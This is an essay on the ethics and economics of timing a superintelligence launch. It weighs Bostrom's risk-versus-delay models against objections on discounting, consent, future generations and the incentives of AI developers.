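Discounting means caring less about a year of life the further away it is. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and the 40 years people already expect are worth 18. Success would then be worth less than twice people's present life expectancy, rather than 35 times, so the 97% figure falls to 44%. The 97% holds only if people care as much about being alive in the year 3000 as about being alive next year.

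Life after a successful launch might also be better, with less illness and poverty, which favours launching earlier. But if safety research were cutting the risk by 10% a year, it would still be better to wait until the risk fell to about 34%, even if life afterwards were infinitely good, because waiting would improve the odds of reaching that life. A large enough improvement in quality of life also reverses the effect of discounting, since impatient people want the better life to start soon.

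The last refinement makes each extra year worth less than the one before. Few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails. Using estimates from health economics, Bostrom assumes that doubling a person's discounted years multiplies their value by about 1.67. This lengthens the waits somewhat, but if the risk starts at 50%, launching on the best date still carries a 21% chance of killing everyone.

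### Fast to the capability, then a pause

Bostrom advises reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He reasons that safety researchers can learn much more from a finished system than from its weaker predecessors. They can test it under controlled conditions and use its own abilities to speed up their work.

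In one scenario, the capability already exists, and safety work reduces the risk at an annual rate of 70% for the first 3.6 months, 25% for the following year, 5% for the next five years and 2% after that. An initial risk of 20% falls to about 14% in the first 3.6 months. The best time to launch is after 1.3 years, when the risk is 10.5%. Another year of safety work would lower it by only half a percentage point.

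Suppose instead that the capability is five years away and safety work cuts the risk by 5% a year until then. If the risk starts at 20% and developers can go as fast as they like, the best plan is to build the system immediately and pause for 1.3 years before launching it, 3.7 years before the capability would otherwise have arrived. If the risk starts at 80%, speeding up development no longer helps, and the launch should come 2.2 years after the capability arrives.

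The advice depends on these assumed rates of progress and on someone being able to pause. To pause for 1.3 years, a developer needs a lead of that length or an agreement with its rivals, but Bostrom estimates that the leaders are a few months ahead. If developers rushed to reach the capability and then could not pause, they would launch at the full 20% risk, which five years of ordinary safety work would have reduced to 15.5%.

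Bostrom nevertheless prefers a pause by a leading company to one imposed by governments, because a company's pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A government ban could last too long, push the work into military programmes, or move it to less careful countries. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a ban, AI might advance explosively once it ended. An international ban would avoid some of these problems, but enforcing it might require a dangerous amount of central power. Any of these could happen, but Bostrom does not estimate how likely they are, so we cannot use them to judge whether a particular pause would do more harm than good.

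Safety tests can delay a launch or bring it forward. Bostrom models a developer that does not know whether its system's initial risk is 1%, 99% or one of five levels in between. The developer runs a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30% risk fails 30% of the time. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 years to 5.1 and reduces the average risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, with faster safety progress in the middle years, testing brings the launch forward by two years and raises the risk slightly. Such tests mostly identify very risky systems and can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

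### The old, the sick and the young

The averages hide a conflict between age groups. To show it, the table uses a person's own yearly chance of death in the waiting formula instead of the world average. It again assumes safety progress of 10% a year and no discounting. The ages are typical for a rich country.

| Person | Chance of dying in the next year | Highest risk at which launching now is better than waiting |
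|---|---|---|
| Healthy 20-year-old | 0.07% | 0% |
| 50-year-old | 0.4% | 3% |
| 65-year-old | 1.5% | 12% |
| 80-year-old | 5% | 32% |
| Patient with an even chance of surviving the year | 50% | 87% |

At a risk of 10%, a selfish 80-year-old would launch today and a selfish 50-year-old would wait. Only about a tenth of the world's people are 65 or older, so if everyone voted based only on their own life expectancy, waiting would probably win easily. Under the average-based model, however, launching is the better choice at any risk up to 18.6%.

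Each heart patient can choose when to have her operation, but a superintelligence has one launch date for everybody. If the launch fails, it kills the healthy 20-year-old as well as the dying patient who wanted to launch sooner.

Health and age also give employees of frontier developers a personal reason to wait. Most are young and well paid, so they have more to lose from a failed launch and less to gain from an early one than an elderly person in poor health. Bostrom mentions profit, glory and influence as possible reasons to hurry anyway. He also warns that if the people in charge are always healthy and not very old, each new group may prefer to wait a few more decades, and the launch may never come.

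Old people gain from speed only if the treatments reach them. Bostrom assumes the treatments work for everyone and begin at launch. Suppose instead that 1% of people get the 1,400 years and the other 99% keep their 40. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 53.6 years, so under the simplest model, launching would still be worth a 25% chance of killing everyone. But 99% of people would be risking their lives without gaining any extra years. Bostrom acknowledges that leading countries and developers might gain more than others, but sets the question aside.

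### Priority for the worse off

Bostrom argues that prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone badly off, favours an earlier launch. Poor or ill people have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds, and those who are ill or old may not live to see a safer launch.

Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left to live, on average, than people in rich countries. Their younger populations narrow the gap but do not close it, so he does not think their youth gives them more reason to wait for AI. His argument is weaker for a short delay, which mostly harms people who would die within the next few years.

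Old people count as worse off than young people if we measure the years they have left, but not if we measure the years they have already lived. Bostrom rejects the second measure. In his example, a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He thinks it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it just for having lived fewer years so far.

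He also considers the view that about 70 years make a full life and that later years add little. On that view, a failed launch could deprive the young of the full life that the old have already had, so the launch should come much later. Bostrom answers that old age has limited appeal today because of illness and loneliness, which a successful launch would remove. He adds that the old value their lives highly even now. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

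### Growth, longer lives and spending on safety

The economist Charles Jones has studied the same trade-off, counting income as well as length of life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), as Bostrom summarises it, a planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best choice depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer, and the planner accepts much more risk if the AI also reduces mortality.

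For example, suppose an AI raises incomes by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and people value a year of life at six times their yearly income. Running the AI for another year gains them 10% of a year's income, while the risk of extinction is equivalent to losing 6%, so they should keep going. As they get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to income, and they should stop once a year of life is worth ten years' income.

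If every doubling of income improves wellbeing by the same amount, people should stop using the AI after 40 years, when incomes have risen 55-fold and they have run a 33% risk of extinction. If extra income loses value faster, so that even unlimited wealth would make life only a sixth better than it is now, they should stop after about four and a half years, having run a 4% risk. On that assumption, they would accept at most a 14% chance of extinction in exchange for unlimited wealth, but up to 50% for a doubling of their remaining years, if they valued all years equally. Bostrom's high thresholds therefore come mostly from longer life, and an AI that made everyone rich without extending their lives would justify far less risk.

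In *Life and Growth* (2016), Jones treats safety as a luxury good, which people buy more of as they get richer, and argues that the best course can be to restrain growth or redirect research toward saving lives. Reducing the risk of death can be worth a lot of money even if future generations count for nothing. At the American regulators' figure of $10 million per life, removing a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year of US output per person. Spread over 20 years, that would justify spending more than 5% of output a year if the money removed the risk.

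Faster safety research is also extremely valuable in Bostrom's model. If the initial risk is 50% and research cuts the remaining risk by 50% a year instead of 10%, the best wait before launch falls from 9.4 years to 3.9, the risk at launch falls from 18.6% to 3.4%, and life expectancy rises from about 910 years to about 1,230. People who want an early launch and people who fear one therefore both have reason to fund that research.

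### Would it be right to kill most people to save a few?

Readers challenged Bostrom's assumptions when he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, an online forum. One pointed to a footnote under which the probability of extinction can also be read as the expected fraction of people who die. On that reading, a 97% chance that everyone dies is no worse in the simplest model than the certain death of 97% of people, with 1,400 years of life for the remaining 3%. Most people would find the second option horrifying, yet the first is arguably worse, because in the second the survivors could at least have children and rebuild.

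Bostrom replied that the model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy and leaves out too much to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may differ morally from letting a technology advance, even when the numbers are the same. A lottery would also give some people very long lives and kill others, which matters to anyone who objects to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances.

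The first reply is fair, but it doesn't remove the problem, because launch in his more detailed models also comes at risks that most people would find shocking. In the reader's example, the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, and launch in the timing model comes at a risk of 32%, with a life expectancy of 774 years. The distinction between killing and letting a technology advance is also awkward for a developer, which would be launching the system itself.

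Another reader objected that Bostrom treats death as the worst possible outcome. A superintelligence that obeyed a few powerful people might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If half of all failures led to 1,400 years of life as bad as present life is good, the highest acceptable risk in the simplest model would fall from 97% to 65%.

### Other routes to a longer life

The surgery comparison assumes that nothing else can save the patient. Several readers complained that Bostrom neglected anti-ageing medicine and cryonics, the freezing of bodies or brains in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would be a good reason to launch later, but noted that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics and that anti-ageing research has been slow so far. AI might speed up that research before superintelligence arrives, which he takes as another reason for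 any pause to come late.

His paper does include the case in which medicine succeeds first. If death rates fell to their post-launch level as soon as the capability existed, the best pause starting from a 50% risk would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 with a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%. But he gives no probability that this will happen, and his main results leave it out. If ordinary medicine had a one-in-five chance of giving people alive today the same 1,400 years, their life expectancy without superintelligence would rise to 312 years, and the highest acceptable risk in the simplest model would be 78%. If medicine's chance were one in two, the highest acceptable risk would be 49%.

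### Children and the future of the world

An old woman might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake. Bostrom replies that her grandchildren might want an earlier one for her sake, so concern for relatives roughly cancels out. This is plausible for living relatives, but it leaves out many people's wish for the world to carry on after everyone now alive has died. A failed launch would completely defeat that wish. Bostrom says it belongs in a separate analysis of how to minimise the risk of extinction, which he had set aside and might never write.

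Even a modest concern for future generations can justify a much longer delay. One reader reran the timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for those generations. With a 20% initial risk and safety progress of 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch would fall from 18.6% to about 6%.

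It is uncertain how strongly people hold this concern. Readers who thought it was strong pointed to nuclear waste rules designed for centuries ahead. Others pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey in which respondents asked directly did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad.

### Who agreed to the operation?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. A surgeon needs the patient's agreement, and Häggström thinks that launching superintelligence should require the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He doubts they would give it. He expects that most people, if asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, would reject the question rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%.

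Häggström also accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, which means advancing a bold claim (here, that the world should hurry) and retreating when challenged to a modest one (that hurrying follows from a particular moral view). Bostrom writes that his analysis implies no particular policy, but Häggström fears that powerful people will read it as advice. That fear has some basis, since Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, headed his summary of the paper in the newsletter *Import AI 445* "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

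Bostrom answered similar complaints on LessWrong. He said he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole of ethics, but that it might be part of a more plausible view and was worth working out separately. On consent, he replied that a patient who makes the final decision still benefits from an analysis of the risks, and that we can study the consequences of a launch without settling who should decide on it. This reply answers the charge that the calculation is useless, but leaves open whether a company could rely on it to launch without asking anyone. The differences between age groups make such a launch harder to defend, because many of the people the company put at risk would have been better off waiting.

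## People not yet born

If humanity survives for long, nearly everyone who will ever gain or lose from advanced AI has not been born yet. These people cannot consent to a launch, vote, buy a subscription, sue, or accept payment for a risk. Investors value a developer partly on sales to future customers, but at a 9% discount rate, a dollar of profit 50 years from now adds only about a cent to the company's value today. Future victims of a missed danger have no such effect on the developer's accounts.

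### A year of delay and a percentage point of risk

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with an argument for hurrying. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has roughly 10 trillion stars, and each might support 10 billion people. If humanity will eventually settle them, each second of delay loses more than 10 trillion potential lives.

Bostrom then argued that preventing extinction matters more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny part of what is possible, while extinction loses all of it. He was reasoning from the total utilitarian view, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, whoever those people turn out to be. Existential risk is the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom concluded that, on the total utilitarian view, cutting this risk by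 one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

A smaller example shows where the 10 million comes from. Suppose humanity will last a billion years after it has safe advanced AI, with 100 million births a year. A false alarm that postpones the start by a year loses 100 million lives. Extinction loses a billion times as many, so a 1% chance of extinction loses as many lives on average as 10 million years of delay. The number of births per year doesn't change this result, because it affects both losses equally.

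In the release formula, avoiding the delay gains one year and a miss loses a billion years, so the release threshold is about one in a billion. Nobody can measure a risk that small, and a year of waiting exposes humanity to nuclear war and other dangers that are much more likely. Someone who holds the total view should therefore choose whichever course makes extinction less likely, and can give almost no weight to the delay itself.

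This reasoning assumes that the future ends on a fixed date, such as when the stars burn out. The philosopher Toby Ord questions that assumption in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). If humanity would destroy itself soon after some particular invention, slowing all progress by a year would also postpone the end by a year. Humanity would then lose nothing overall and gain a year at today's quality of life. Ord does not say which kind of ending is more likely, only that the value of faster progress depends on it.

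Bostrom's figure also depends on the danger passing. David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that the more dangerous the future is, the less we gain by reducing today's risk. Suppose humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction in every century, forever. On average, it would complete four more centuries. Reducing this century's risk to 19% would raise that average by five years. The same one-point reduction is therefore worth 10 million years if later centuries are safe, but only five if each carries a 20% risk.

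### Who is worse off in a damaged world?

Some missed dangers would leave survivors, whose descendants would live in a worse world. The philosopher Derek Parfit found a difficulty with counting those descendants as victims, now called the non-identity problem. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983), he compared two cases. In the first, a lazy technician fails to check a tank of nuclear waste, and two centuries later a leak kills and injures thousands of people. They would have existed whether or not he checked it, so he has made them worse off.

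In Parfit's other case, a community chooses an energy policy that raises living standards for two centuries and then causes a similar catastrophe. The policy also changes whom people marry and when they conceive children. A child conceived a month later comes from a different egg and sperm and is a different person. Parfit noted that a British miners' strike in 1974 changed the timing of thousands of conceptions because it made television close down an hour early. After two centuries, nobody alive would have existed under the safer policy. If the victims' lives are still worth living, the risky policy was not worse for any of them.

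Releasing a popular AI model will probably change who is born. If a model helped someone create a crop disease that left the world hungrier for centuries, the people of 2226 could not truthfully say that they would have been better off had the developer held it back, because different people would then have been born. People left poorer in a world that paused AI could not say that the pause had made them worse off either, because the richer people who would have lived without it would also have been different people. This is the non-identity problem, and it weakens both complaints equally.

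It doesn't excuse ordinary carelessness. If a developer stores a model's weights badly and thieves use them 50 years later, the careless storage will have had almost no effect on who was born, so the victims are like the technician's.

The problem also arises in court. When doctors fail to warn a couple about a genetic disorder and the couple has an affected child, the child sometimes sues. Most courts reject these claims, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, because with better advice the parents would have had a different child. Courts might reject claims from people harmed by a release centuries earlier for the same reason, even if the developer still existed.

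Parfit argued that an act can be wrong even if it harms no particular person. He imagined two medical programmes. With either one, 1,000 healthy children would be born each year instead of 1,000 with a disability. The first treats women who are already pregnant, so it benefits children who would have been born anyway. The second advises women to wait two months before conceiving, so different children are born. Parfit thought the programmes equally worthwhile, which suggests that a damaged future is just as bad when the choice that damages it also changes who is born.

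The philosopher David Boonin accepts instead that such choices aren't wrong if everyone's life is worth living. He thinks they seem wrong because we confuse them with ordinary cases, in which people who are badly off have usually lost something. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people who understand the difference still condemn the choices. Parfit's answer is more convincing for AI, because it would be strange if a developer could ruin life in the twenty-third century without being at fault, just because its product had also changed who was born.

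### Extinction leaves nobody to complain

The same number of people will exist whichever of Parfit's medical programmes is chosen. Extinction is harder to judge because it prevents future people from existing at all. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that we have moral reason to make people happy, but no moral reason for or against creating happy people. If he is right, a missed danger that kills everyone is terrible for the 8 billion people alive, but the absence of future generations doesn't make it worse.

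Bostrom considered this person-affecting view in 2003. If nobody alive will live long enough to benefit from settling space, each person would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. That loss is in the same range as those from poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction is very important but does not outrank everything else. If some people alive might live that long, they have to balance speed against safety, a problem he took up in 2026.

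On the total view, by contrast, the lost future is nearly all of the harm. The usual objection is that this view ranks a vast population whose lives are barely worth living above a smaller, flourishing one if the vast population has more total wellbeing. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Other theories avoid it but have their own problems. Judging by average wellbeing, for instance, would make it wrong to create a very happy child whenever everyone else was even happier.

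Someone can reject the total view and still give extinction special weight. If a potential life counted for a millionth of an actual one, the 100 million billion lives in the example above would count for as much as 100 billion actual lives. Narveson would reply that potential lives should count for nothing. Floris (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that people in the distant future do not have equal moral status with us. On this view, the far future cannot be what matters most about our actions, but it can still be a key priority.

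### What slower growth costs descendants

False alarms can also leave later generations poorer, because growth compounds. Suppose new AI models would raise growth in income per person from 2% to 3% a year. The table shows average income as a multiple of today's.

| When developers release it | After 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2.1 | 4.4 | 19.2 |
| One year late | 2.1 | 4.3 | 19.0 |
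| Ten years late | 1.9 | 4.0 | 17.4 |
| Never | 1.6 | 2.7 | 7.2 |

A false alarm that delays release by a year leaves everyone afterwards about 1% poorer than they would have been. With world output at $100 trillion, the loss is $1 trillion in the first year and grows by 3% a year. At a discount rate of 5%, its present value is about $50 trillion. This is a serious argument against needless delay, although the people who lose the 1% a century from now will be 19 times as rich as we are. The loss would be smaller if research continued during the delay and growth then caught up.

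Giving up the technology altogether would leave people 62% poorer after a century, so a false alarm harms descendants most if a pause becomes permanent. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed*, a post on an online forum, argues that a global pause would make long stagnation more likely. Another post, *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, gives the example of American nuclear power, where regulation probably slowed economic growth for decades but other industries kept growing. The bottom row of the table similarly assumes that income still grows at 2% a year without the new AI.

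### Can faster growth prevent extinction?

Slow growth might make later generations less likely to exist, which would be worse than making them poorer. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts from the fact that the world is already dangerous. If technology stopped where it is and the risk of catastrophe stayed at 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000. Almost all of this risk comes from human inventions. The paper cites an estimate that natural disasters such as asteroid impacts have less than a one in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year.

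If better technology eventually makes the world safe, moving faster means spending less time in danger. At an annual risk of 0.1%, the total risk over a century is 9.5%, but it falls to 4.9% if humanity gets through the same stage in 50 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call danger that comes from having a technology "state risk".

Wealth strengthens the effect because, as in Jones's *Life and Growth*, people buy more safety as they get richer. Risk may therefore rise as technology advances and later fall, much as pollution does in some countries as they develop. In one simulation, the risk is 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years. Humanity then has a 65% chance of never suffering a man-made existential catastrophe. Jumping ten years ahead along this path raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points, which to a total utilitarian would be worth far more than ten years of extra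 prosperity.

The argument depends on several conditions. The yearly risk must eventually fall toward zero quickly enough, or a catastrophe will come however fast or slowly development proceeds. In the version of the model with a safety policy, the risk falls this way only if each doubling of consumption adds less to wellbeing than the one before. Protective technologies and policies must also keep pace with AI's abilities. If those abilities advance faster while the safeguards stay on their old timetable, the total risk can rise, and in one of the paper's examples the chance of long-term survival falls to zero.

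Governments must also respond sensibly, at least eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that real policy may be far from ideal. They stress that their argument does not oppose regulating risky technologies, because much of the benefit of growth comes from getting strict safety policy sooner. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on a later version of the paper, gives these conditions little attention and concludes that slowing progress usually makes the collapse of civilisation more likely.

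### When the new technology is the danger

The case for speed is weaker if the danger comes from launching a technology rather than living with it. Suppose the future holds ten risky experiments, each with a 1% chance of ending humanity. The total risk is 9.6% whether they take a century or a decade. If going twice as fast doubles the risk of each experiment because there is less time for checks, the total rises to 18%.

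Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this "transition risk" and model the yearly danger as proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. If safety policy doesn't respond, faster progress lowers the total risk when ζ is below 1, makes no difference when ζ is 1, and raises it when ζ is above 1. In the example, doubling the speed makes each year four times as dangerous, so ζ is 2. A good policy response can make faster progress safer even when ζ is somewhat above 1, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe the overall effect as ambiguous.

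In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. If their models are roughly right, this is strong evidence against permanent stagnation. It is much weaker evidence on whether a developer should release one dangerous system this year or next. *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum post on earlier work, objects that the case for speed probably fails if the coming peak in danger is high enough, as it might be for AI. It adds that most people who worry about these risks want to lower the peak by spending more on safety, rather than to slow growth.

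We can use Bostrom's 2026 waiting formula to weigh the two kinds of risk if we replace each person's chance of dying with humanity's chance of extinction. Suppose launching today carries a 20% risk of extinction, safety work cuts that risk by a tenth each year, and a successful launch would end all other dangers. If the other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction a year, the best time to launch is after 29 years, when the launch risk has fallen to 0.9%. Humanity's chance of survival is then 96%, compared with 80% for launching now. If the other dangers carry a 1% risk a year, the best time to launch is after about eight years, when the launch risk is 8.7%.

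People who counted only their own years of life would wait eight months before launching in Bostrom's simplest timing model. Exposure to other dangers is therefore a good reason to launch eventually, but not at a 20% risk. The calculation assumes that safety work keeps succeeding for decades.

Few advocates of a pause want stagnation. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group, proposed that the United States and China temporarily pause frontier AI research. Its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers" and that people need to avoid the risks if they want the benefits. The pause would harm future generations if it proved needless or never ended, but a delay of a few years would cost them a few per cent of an income much larger than today's.

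### How much the discount rate matters

Economic models of whole countries typically discount the future at about 5% a year, according to *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025). If we applied that rate to lives, one death today would outweigh the deaths of 8 billion people 500 years from now.

Parfit (1983) argued that time itself has no moral importance. A future dollar can count for less because we could invest a smaller sum today and let it grow, but we can't invest a healthy life that way. Distant effects are often less certain, and Parfit thought that when they are, we should discount them for the uncertainty and not for the date.

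Growiec and Prettner identify one kind of uncertainty that affects everybody, the chance that humanity will go extinct. A selfish person also discounts the future for their own death, while a family in which children replace their parents needs to discount only for extinction. In a survey of 80 specialists, the median estimate of extinction risk this century was 6%, or about 0.06% a year. Extinction risk alone cannot explain a discount rate of 5% a year, because that would mean humanity had less than a 1% chance of surviving the century.

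The table applies different rates to a simple choice. Launching now starts a good future at once but risks extinction, while waiting a year makes the launch completely safe.

| Discount rate per year | Weight of a life 100 years from now | Highest risk worth taking to avoid a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 37% | 1% |
| 0.06% (extinction risk only) | 94% | 0.06% |
| Zero, with a future of a billion years | 100% | One in a billion |

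The highest extinction risk worth accepting to avoid a year's delay is almost equal to the annual discount rate, because waiting a year reduces the value of the whole future by about that percentage. Much of the disagreement between people who fear delay and people who fear extinction could therefore come from different discount rates that neither side mentions.

Economists also discount because they expect future people to be richer, so an extra dollar will do them less good. This is a fair reason to worry less about slower growth, but not to worry less about extinction, because a rich person's life is worth no less than a poor person's.

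Growiec and Prettner also warn that discounting the distant future because it may never come weakens the case for protecting it. People who discount in this way should care less about that future if they think extinction is likely, so they have less reason to pay to prevent extinction.

### Present people as stand-ins

Only people alive now can decide how to handle AI's dangers, so people not yet born depend on how far our interests match theirs. Both groups gain from a lower risk of extinction, because whatever prevents later generations from existing would kill us too. Later generations would also benefit from any protection we bought for our own sake. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on such protection would be worthwhile in most of his scenarios.

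If future people count, people alive now may bear a smaller share of the harm of extinction than they receive of the benefit of an earlier release. If they would receive half of the benefit but bear only 1% of the harm, then they would accept odds of danger 50 times as high, if they considered only themselves, as someone who counted everybody. These shares are invented, and on a strict person-affecting view the harm share would be 100%, because the only victims of extinction are the people alive when it happens.

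Most people care about more than themselves. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed a few hundred people in the United States and China. The loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations were among the reasons respondents endorsed most strongly for thinking extinction would be bad. The median American respondent thought that 2% of world income goes to reducing the risk of extinction and that 11% should.

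But the same surveys suggest that this concern is weak when it competes with others. American respondents ranked extinction risk sixth of eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but said it would have to reach 30% to become society's highest priority. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) found in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* that people in Britain and the United States did not think extinction was uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe from which survivors could recover. On the total view, extinction is far worse, because the survivors of such a catastrophe could have descendants.

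People alive today are worst at standing in for people not yet born when a harm takes a long time to appear. If a release would make life better for 80 years and much worse afterwards, nearly everyone who could object to it now would gain from it. Needless delay hurts patients and users today, so some of them will oppose it. A patient who wants a cure this year will campaign against a false alarm, and will also be speaking for later patients. But hardly anyone alive now has a personal reason to campaign against a danger that will first appear in 2150.

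## When the same people gain from AI and are exposed to it

Many people both gain from AI and face its dangers. A nurse may pay for a chatbot, bank online, and save for retirement through a fund that owns shares in Google's parent company. She gains as a user and an investor, but a criminal using AI could empty her bank account. Because of her shares, she isn't strictly an outsider, though she has no more say over releases than her patients do. Anthropic's founders are insiders by any definition, yet a pandemic that began with their model could kill them too. So some people say the critics are wrong to divide the world into insiders who gain and outsiders who suffer.

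### Three roles instead of two groups

In 2007, the philosophers Hélène Hermansson and Sven Ove Hansson proposed describing people by their roles in a decision about risk. The risk-exposed are the people the risk could harm, the beneficiaries gain from taking it, and the decision-makers choose whether to take it. A mountaineer choosing a route has all three roles. A train passenger benefits and is exposed, but the railway decides how fast the train goes. Someone who lives beside a line that carries chlorine may be exposed without ever taking a train.

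By pairing the roles, Hermansson and Hansson arrived at seven questions:

1. How far do the people exposed to the risk benefit from it?
2. Is the distribution of risks and benefits fair?
3. Could redistribution or compensation make it less unfair?
4. How far do the people exposed to the risk decide on it?
5. Do they have all the relevant information about it?
6. Are there people exposed to it whom nobody can inform or include in the decision?
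7. Does the decision-maker benefit from other people's exposure?

Some of these questions have clear answers for frontier AI. A developer benefits from other people's exposure whenever it makes money on a model that could harm them. Those people often lack information. Australia's government, for example, lacked information about the Medicare break-in for weeks after OpenAI learned of it. Babies cannot take part in any decision. Compensation can make fraud less unfair but is useless after extinction. Question 1 is harder because the answer differs from person to person.

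### Who has which role

*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) turns the roles into a three-step method. The analyst first lists the people concerned and their roles, then looks for troubling combinations of roles, and finally asks whether each person's benefits outweigh their own risks, how risks and benefits are distributed, whose rights are at stake, and who has power over whom. Hansson wants this done alongside an ordinary analysis of probabilities and severities. *Risk, Overdiagnosis and Ethical Justifications* (Rogers, Entwistle and Carter, 2019) explains that his approach also considers whether people accept a risk and how much they can influence it.

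Two combinations are especially troubling. People who benefit and decide but are not exposed have a reason to take risks with other people's safety. People who are only exposed get nothing in return and cannot refuse the risk.

In *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups*, Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues (2025) applied the method to rollups, services that process blockchain payments more cheaply. In 86% of the 129 projects they examined, the operators could change the software instantly, leaving users no time to withdraw their money first. Users benefit from lower fees, but the researchers point out that someone who saves a little on one payment while risking everything he has deposited is close to being only exposed to the risk.

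The table gives the roles of six people when a frontier developer releases a model.

| Person | Benefits if the model is safe? | Exposed to fraud and break-ins? | Exposed to a pandemic or extinction? | Helps decide on release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder of the developer | Yes, through shares and prestige | Yes, but can afford protection | Yes | Yes |
| Paying user | Yes, by using the model | Yes | Yes | No, only on whether to subscribe |
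| Retired saver | Yes, through a fund and better medical care | Yes, with savings to steal | Yes | No, the fund manager votes the shares |
| Displaced worker | Gets lower prices but loses wages | Yes | Yes | No |
| Person without internet access | Slightly, through clinics and cheaper goods | Indirectly, through hospitals and banks | Yes | No |
| Child | Yes, mostly later in life | Yes, mostly through parents and schools | Yes, with the most years to lose | No |

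With fraud, the founder has the benefit and the control but little of the exposure. He makes money on every subscription a swindler buys, and nearly all of the swindler's victims are other people. With extinction, he benefits, has control and is exposed himself, but his choices also put eight billion other people at risk.

The displaced worker fits the scheme badly because she can lose even if the developer has missed no danger. If a model does her job safely and cheaply, she still loses her wage. Everyone else in the table gets something, so on a strict reading only she might count as purely exposed. But a person without internet access may gain a few dollars from a release that makes the founder a billion, and a yes-or-no table hides that difference. It also hides a difference between AI and the rollups. A longer warning period would have let users leave the rollups, but cancelling a chatbot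 subscription doesn't protect anyone from a pandemic.

### Developers would die too

Some people who write about AI risk make a stronger objection. They argue that extinction isn't an ordinary externality, because the developer suffers it too. A factory owner can profit from pollution while living far from the smoke, but an AI developer couldn't escape extinction. A rational developer that knew the true danger therefore wouldn't want to rush. On this view, a developer that releases a system that kills everyone must have misjudged the system, so the problem is ignorance rather than incentives.

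The right remedy depends on the cause of the problem. If developers leave other people to bear the harm from their systems, a government can tax the developers or make them liable. If nobody can foresee what a system will do, a tax achieves little, and the government should pay for research into how AI is likely to develop.

Fear for one's own life changes the decision to release a model. Suppose a model would bring the world $1 trillion if it is safe and kill everyone if it isn't. The developer gets 5% of the benefit, so a founder who owns 2% of the company gains $1 billion. If he were immune to the danger, he would release the model at almost any risk. But he already has $20 billion and a great deal to live for. Suppose he would pay $100 million to remove a 0.1% chance of dying, which means he values his life at $100 billion. He would then release the model only if the odds of extinction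 were below 1 to 100.

That is still far too high for everyone else. The $1 trillion comes to $125 for each person on Earth. At the $10 million a life used earlier, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, so society's limit is odds of 1 to 80,000. The founder's limit is 800 times as high. He has counted his own death in full and ignored all the others. (The $100 billion measures how much he prefers living to having more money. It doesn't make his life worth more than anyone else's.)

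The objection works better when the main benefit is a longer life, as in Bostrom's model of superintelligence. If everyone got them, extra centuries of health might be worth about as much to the nurse as to the founder. The founder's share of the benefit would then about equal his share of the harm, which would remove his selfish reason to release too early. The objection is weakest for a technology that would mainly make its owners richer.

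### Is it ignorance or incentives?

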